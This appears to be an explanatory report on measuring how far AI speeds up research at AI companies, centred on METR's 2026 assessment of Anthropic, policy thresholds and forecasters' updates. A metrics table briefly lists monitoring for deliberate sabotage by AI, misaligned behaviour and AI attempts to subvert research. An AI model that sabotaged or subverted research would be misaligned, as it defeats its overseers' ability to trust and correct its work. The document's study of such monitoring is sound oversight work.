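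### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic's automation index is closer to what forecasters want because it covers research as a whole. By the company's count, Claude "led" under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, meaning that it completed the work on its own with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the starting point as 1% in March, which makes the rise slightly faster.

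The index doesn't convert directly into speed. If people had previously done that 26% and now spent the time on the remaining 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). If Claude is leading extra work that people would otherwise have skipped, the gain could be close to zero. Research could also be more than 1.35 times as fast, since Claude helps people with much of the other 74%.

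In the index, the odds that Claude led a piece of work were about 35 times as high in August as in February. If the odds grew by the same factor over the next six months, Claude would lead 92% of the work by February 2027. This projection uses only two data points and assumes that the last tasks are as easy to automate as the first, but companies naturally automate the easiest work first. Breaking the index down by type of work would help, because it would show whether Claude's share had stayed near zero in any part of research.

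OpenAI's automated research intern is harder to place on this scale because it is defined by its ability to do well-defined tasks of a few days, not by the share of the work it does. OpenAI later reported that agents succeeded on only 35% of real tasks that take four to eight hours, so the claim must allow for many failures, substantial human help, or tasks that are much better defined than usual. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. The intern is good evidence of assisted research, but not of how much faster research goes.

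### Whether progress itself has sped up

Faster capability gains are the most direct evidence of a speed-up, but they don't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies introduced these models in late 2024, when AI was giving researchers little measurable help, so most of the acceleration came from a method that people had developed. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

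Results in public fields offer a check that doesn't depend on company data. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the rate of discovery around January 2026.

| Field | Examples | METR's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL, an encryption library: 6 in 2025, 39 by 5 August 2026. cURL, a data-transfer tool: 9 in 2025, 36 by 24 June 2026. | Sharp acceleration |
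| Mathematics | Three problems from well-known lists solved with AI in 2026 | Some acceleration, but hard to measure |
| Optimisation | Seven long-running series, including chess engines, compression and small-model training | No clear acceleration |

The rise in vulnerabilities partly reflects how much people have spent looking for them, and a rise in discoveries doesn't always mean a rise in important ones. In one database, disclosed vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while those that attackers were known to exploit grew by only 10%, though exploitation often comes later. In mathematics, the monthly number of combinatorics papers nearly doubled between January and July, but this measures activity more than progress.

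Optimisation most resembles AI research. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in pace, and the only modification credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. AI has contributed five improvements to the public contest to train a small GPT model quickly, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress. METR finds these small gains puzzling, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a simple model, run at trivial cost, had improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried.

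The result is evidence against a large speed-up in public work on algorithms up to August 2026. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, which spend far more on running models and have good reasons to keep their best methods secret. METR also used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warns that mistakes probably remain.

### The thresholds in company policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said in advance what level of automated research would concern them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In April 2026, the company tested Mythos Preview against "a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace of our AI progress", according to its system card, quoted by Kwa. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis.

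The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

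Anthropic's threshold, a doubling, is much lower than OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. By Greenblatt's formula, with compute unchanged, a doubling requires researcher uplift of 3.5, and a fivefold speed-up requires about 19. Either threshold could be reached late for someone worried about the overall pace of progress. Kwa points out that Anthropic counts only the part due to AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, AI's contribution would be a doubling, but overall progress would be about five times as fast.

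### Fixing a test in advance

People who decide what results mean only after seeing them can fit almost any result to the view they already hold. A useful test specifies in advance the measure, the baseline period, the deadline, who will score it, and how the scorer will separate AI's contribution from that of compute and staff. Anthropic's doubling is a clear number, but Kwa notes that the company hasn't published its method for estimating AI's share, so outsiders can't score it.

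Careful wording may not ensure that forecasters understand a question about AI speedup the same way. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. They defined this by the growth in effective compute over a two-year period, but some participants still seemed to understand the question differently.

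Readers can also interpret a result better if they estimate beforehand how likely it would be if the claim were true and if it were false. For example, a reader might think there is a 30% chance that acceleration will become self-sustaining by 2030. A company then announces that AI writes 95% of its code. If the reader had put the probability of such an announcement at 95% if the claim were true and 90% if it were false, the news should raise their estimate only from 30% to 31%.

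Now suppose the test is whether capability gains speed up again in a year when growth in compute and staff does not. The reader gives this a 50% chance if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. Seeing the speed-up would raise the reader's probability that the claim is true from 30% to 68%, and not seeing it would lower that probability to 19%. These likelihoods are invented, but a reader who writes down their own before the result arrives will find it harder to explain the result away.

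| Stage | Would raise confidence | Would lower it | Would do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted research: AI gives large help | In fixed-task trials, researchers with newer models finish much sooner at equal quality | Well-run trials keep finding small savings, or the savings disappear once people fix the errors | A higher share of AI-written code, or another informal staff poll |
| Full automation | Agents choose questions and produce papers that reviewers accept as often as people's, without knowing who wrote them | Several generations of models still fail at the same few steps | AI leads more of the routine work |
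| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up while growth in compute and staff stays flat | Companies run far more AI researchers, but algorithms improve no faster | One year of faster progress while spending also grows faster |

### What companies could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track.

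| Type | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; the same compared with people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; misaligned behaviour; gains in compute efficiency |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work and when people find them; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
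| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute as a share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

About half of these concern human oversight more than speed. The division of compute may be the most valuable for estimating the speed-up, because it would help establish how much companies spend on running AI researchers, which is the missing figure needed to estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

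Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, since each can mislead. A fall in the number of researchers might be a sign of automation, but the number could also rise until shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable while they do the last tasks AI can't. A company could also employ fewer researchers because it was short of money. If staff numbers fell while internal AI use rose and algorithms improved faster, automation would be a much better explanation.

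### The case for outside visibility

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues argued that governments should be able to see such data. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They consider an intelligence explosion possible but far from certain. AI companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the question, because they use their new models internally before releasing them.

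The case for taking a rapid acceleration in software progress seriously starts with the feedback strength, r. Ho and Whitfill estimate r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, one calculation finds that software progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings would take about 17 months.

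They acknowledge that the uncertainty is large. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and growth in compute may have inflated both these estimates and Forethought's. They call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and they found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

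They want more data mainly because of this uncertainty. They propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Independent evaluators might also test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Most existing reporting rules either don't cover internal research or don't specify which indicators to report.

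Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's evidence, as METR did in an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. The staff survey used as evidence had too small a sample and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

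Visibility also has drawbacks. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that governments could abuse powers over AI research, for example by slowing down every company except a favoured one. Publishing the details might also help competitors go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this as a reason for withholding much of the evidence in METR's November assessment. Companies could reduce the problem by reporting confidentially to governments and auditors, but everyone else would then have to trust the few people who had seen the data.

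## A worked assessment of Anthropic in October 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest outside account so far of how much AI speeds up research at an AI company. Nearly all of its measurements are about assisted research, specifically how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October and how much of that improvement was due to AI. Forecasters also used it as evidence about full automation and self-sustaining acceleration, though it is much stronger evidence for one than for the other.

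### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, including about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

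According to METR's own summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi, the information it could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning over time, training compute in each domain, staff numbers, code output, and surveys of each team. METR also saw how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, a figure that economists studying the feedback loop had been unable to find in public sources.

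METR's access was limited, as the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. Working with them made sense because METR thought they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration, but it means METR reached its own judgement on data that Anthropic had largely gathered.

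Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic kept the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

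The public therefore has the judgement of well-informed people but only part of the evidence behind it. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that readers have to trust it more than they ideally should. One reason to give the judgement some weight is that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the data. Another is that METR publicly criticised Anthropic's own account of its progress on the same day. thezvi thinks Congress should ask to see the full version, which was about 100 pages long.

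### A pace 1.9 times as fast

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to the passages thezvi quotes, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at its earlier pace in one year.

Several other estimates are in circulation, and they answer slightly different questions:

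| Estimate | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | thezvi |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
| METR's main estimate, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | thezvi |
| METR's estimates under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| METR's estimate when it includes models from all developers | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
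| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | thezvi |

The 95% interval covers only the noise in the data, assuming that METR analysed them correctly. Depending on choices such as which models to include and where to split the series, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Quoting only the interval therefore makes the result sound firmer than it is. The staff who worked on the assessment didn't all agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

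Bot Mutiny reports that METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's. Only the first explanation would be a reason to distrust the 1.9.

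A small error in the earlier pace would change the estimated speed-up a lot. On METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 index points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. If Anthropic's models had instead been gaining 18 points a year, the speed-up would be 1.6. METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The index also consists of well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR said the acceleration might be limited to such tasks and that messier work might not have sped up as much, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar objection, that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do inside companies. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because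 the company hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His argument is a good reason not to read the 1.9 as the speed-up of all research, but it doesn't show how fast Anthropic's models were improving at messy work.

### Ruling out training compute

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute that grows at a steady rate adds a steady number of points a year, so it can explain a change in the pace only if its growth rate changes. METR therefore didn't have to show that compute had stopped growing.

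Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's training compute grew fourfold a year both before and after October 2025. Compute would then have doubled twice a year in both periods, which would explain why scores rose in both but not why they rose faster in the second. If growth had instead increased from fourfold to sixteenfold a year, compute would have doubled four times a year in the second period, and that alone could have doubled the pace at which scores rose. METR could make this comparison directly because it had the figures for each domain of training, which outsiders would need to repeat it.

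The finding covers only training compute, and a company also uses compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for serving customers. METR could therefore be right even if its critics are right that Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing faster than its capabilities. Some of that spending may have paid for chips to run thousands of AI agents that sped up the research. But the finding doesn't rule out the possibility that research sped up because researchers had more chips for experiments, which would be a cause other than AI.

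### How much of it was due to AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI, a figure that Bot Mutiny describes as a judgement with substantial uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the extra progress is 0.9 of the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and everything else alone about 1.2 times as fast.

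Most of this came from people using AI as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, though there were signs that these contributions would soon matter more. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the pace first rose, and that AI's share had grown since.

Staff estimated much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, people who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these polls little weight, partly because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. A researcher who can prepare experiments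 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for the chips to run them.

The polls also fit badly with the index. By Greenblatt's rough formula, if compute stayed the same, researchers who were really 12 times as productive would make research almost four times as fast (12^0.55 ≈ 3.9), which is above METR's whole range for the speed-up. Applied in reverse to a speed-up of 1.7, the formula gives a researcher uplift of about 2.6, close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 from Anthropic's code output. The two estimates rest on different data, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, though both depend on the same formula.

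METR described the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. The answers would also be consistent with AI quadrupling it, so they do little to narrow the range.

### One jump with a new model family

The acceleration might be a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models were a new family, larger than its Opus models, and one large step can look like a steeper slope. Progress at the earlier rate of 15 points a year, plus a one-time jump of 14, would also give the year's total of 29. The pace would then return to 15 points a year, and anyone who had extended the steeper line would greatly overestimate progress in 2027.

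If Mythos was a one-time jump rather than the start of faster progress, later models should have improved at the old pace. Thezvi concedes that one could argue for a one-time jump from the public models alone. METR's chart also includes unreleased models, labeled Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, months after Mythos Preview, and they scored higher than a single jump followed by progress at the old pace would explain.

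*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redraws the chart in several ways to test this. The version that combines a jump at Mythos with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. With an earlier slope of 15 points a year, the new slope would add about 12 points in the six months after the jump, compared with 7.5 at the old pace. So even on a reading fairly favourable to the jump, most of the acceleration remains.

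The points after the jump provide less evidence than their number suggests. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, they are hardly independent measurements, and a few more months of data could still change the slope a lot.

The jump is also hard to explain by model size, because a larger model normally takes more compute to train, and METR found no acceleration in training compute. Anthropic might have saved up its usual growth in compute for one large model, but then later models should have fallen back towards the old trend.

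### A speed-up that came late

The slope may have changed for a reason other than AI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change could be the same speed-up a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because they weren't yet good enough. And each company has sped up only once, whereas one might expect the industry's pace to have doubled twice if a second cause had been added to the first.

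This would also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. A baseline with OpenAI's 2025 models already includes one acceleration, so a second company catching up would change the total less.

METR agrees that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. But for AI to account for 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, the effect of those causes must have mostly faded, and as nostalgebraist reads the data, OpenAI's faster pace lasted after its own change. METR needs a reason why Anthropic's case was different. It may have one, because it saw Anthropic's records on reinforcement learning, but Anthropic has redacted that reason. Since readers can't evaluate it, the 80% figure deserves less confidence for now than the 1.9 figure.

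Some of the data needed to test this explanation became public in December, when Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, released the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI had published its own curve a month earlier. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning caused the whole acceleration, this loss should have kept falling at its old rate through late 2025 and 2026. If AI was making researchers faster at everything, the loss should have started to fall faster, unless pretraining was unusually hard to speed up.

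The next year should provide a better test. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, Anthropic's pace should stay near its present level even as Claude takes over more of the research. If AI is the main cause, the pace should keep rising.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

These questions matter in practice because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this assessment than before, because models were now solving nearly all of its most concrete tests.

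METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

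METR is right about this. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true of the company's central estimate, but it would have been just as true of an estimate of 1.2, so readers could not tell that the actual estimate was almost 2. METR concluded overall that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

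METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats acceleration and danger as separate questions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

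Anthropic next published a figure in the September system card for Opus 5.5, which put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The actual speed-up could therefore have been above or below the threshold of 2. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of it and of Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

METR's central estimates put AI's contribution slightly short of doubling the pace. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times, since 80% of the extra 1.25 is 1. Both 2.25 and 1.6 are well inside METR's interval, so the data aren't precise enough to separate a company just above the threshold from one just below it. The answer also depends on how the policy's wording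 divides credit between AI and other causes. Cotra's reading is reasonable, and so was the doubt Anthropic expressed in its private version. The public version is harder to defend because it gave readers only one side of that doubt.

Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, didn't say in his response whether the threshold had been crossed. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them. He also promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic, including the company's status under its policy.

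Kaplan's article of 4 December discusses which measurements companies could use to agree on limits, and includes trends for both pretraining loss and the capabilities index. It responds to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had proposed that companies commit not to pass certain levels of loss until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty is that pretraining loss, by definition, does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could make its models much better without changing it.

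Whether AI's contribution was 1.9 or 2.1 makes little difference to someone judging a takeoff argument, but the dispute matters more for governance. Anthropic chose a threshold that it had to score itself, using an estimate whose error range was far wider than its distance from the threshold. A company in that position could publish the estimate and the error range so that readers can see how close it is.

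### Davidson's three stages

People who already expected rapid progress changed their minds least. thezvi made only minor updates, and said that anyone making a major one must have been wrong before. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That projection is about when research will be automated. Tom Davidson of Forethought was unusually careful to answer separately whether progress would then keep speeding up.

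Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards early full automation because AI was both better at AI research and improving faster than he had realised. The first meant there was less left to automate, and the two effects multiply. For example, if a forecaster expected automation in four years, then learned that a quarter of the remaining distance was already covered and that progress was twice as fast as expected, the estimate would fall to a year and a half (4 × 0.75 / 2).

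Davidson made only a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the assessment implies about each, with compute held fixed:

1. More capable models supply more research labour.
2. More research labour increases the total research effort, which also needs compute.
3. More research effort produces more capable models.

The first stage looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in index scores seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour.

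The evidence on the second stage is mixed. If AI labour caused the doubling in the pace of research, it did so without faster growth in compute. That would rule out the strict form of a view some economists hold, that research can't go faster unless labour and compute both grow faster. On that view, the extra AI labour would have had almost no effect.

But a bottleneck could still appear later. If a company's chips limited research to three times its old pace, however many AI researchers it had, the limit would not yet be visible in October 2026, because research would be running at only twice the old pace. Davidson always considered this kind of bottleneck the most plausible. Progress could also slow if the best new algorithms appear only when training runs get larger, as in the extreme model where better methods add nothing until the company has more chips.

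METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is weak. METR said that it wasn't confident in the result and that its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding is useful for a forecast about 2027, but of little use for predicting what would happen after full automation, when the amount of AI labour might be far larger.

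Davidson thinks the third stage is a little stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as when reinforcement learning opened up a new source of gains, and not from more research effort. Anyone who accepts that there was a speed-up but doubts, like nostalgebraist, that AI labour produced it has to conclude that research effort paid off better than expected. That would strengthen the third stage and leave the first two about where they were. However, the gains from one new training method may run out, so this kind of evidence is not a good guide to how long the returns will last.

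Davidson concludes that the assessment is good but not overwhelming evidence for accelerating progress, and that it "still could go either way". He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures forecasters seem to be. He also says that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he doesn't think society could handle that.

METR's main comparison supports his caution. It compares the pace before October 2025 with a faster pace afterwards, so it shows that the pace rose, perhaps only once. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising, and a year of data is too short to distinguish that from a single increase.

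### Updating two beliefs by different amounts

A reader can put the difference between the two conclusions into numbers. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that before the assessment, the reader gave a 30% chance to early full automation, say by the end of 2028. The reader thinks that findings like METR's had an 80% chance of appearing if early automation is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. The new probability is

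(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 53%

The reader also gave a 40% chance that acceleration would sustain itself once AI research was fully automated. METR's findings are only slightly more likely if this is true than if it is false, because a company can double its pace with AI assistance whether or not the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. With likelihoods of 60% and 50%, the new probability is

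(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.54 ≈ 44%

So the same evidence raises the reader's belief about timing by 23 percentage points and their belief about acceleration by four. A typical takeoff argument needs both to be true. If the two are independent, the reader's probability that both are true rises from 12% to about 24%. Almost all of that increase comes from the belief about timing, since changing only the belief about acceleration would have raised the probability to 13%.

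The calculation also shows why thezvi and others were not very impressed. Someone who already gave early automation an 80% chance would raise it only to 91% using the same likelihoods.

The redactions affect the likelihoods too. A reader who can't tell how well the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions might put the likelihood of the findings at 60% rather than 80% if early automation is coming, and at 40% rather than 30% if it isn't. A 30% belief in early automation would then rise only to 39%. If Anthropic published more of the evidence, and it was as strong as METR's staff found it, that reader would have reason to raise the figure to 53%.
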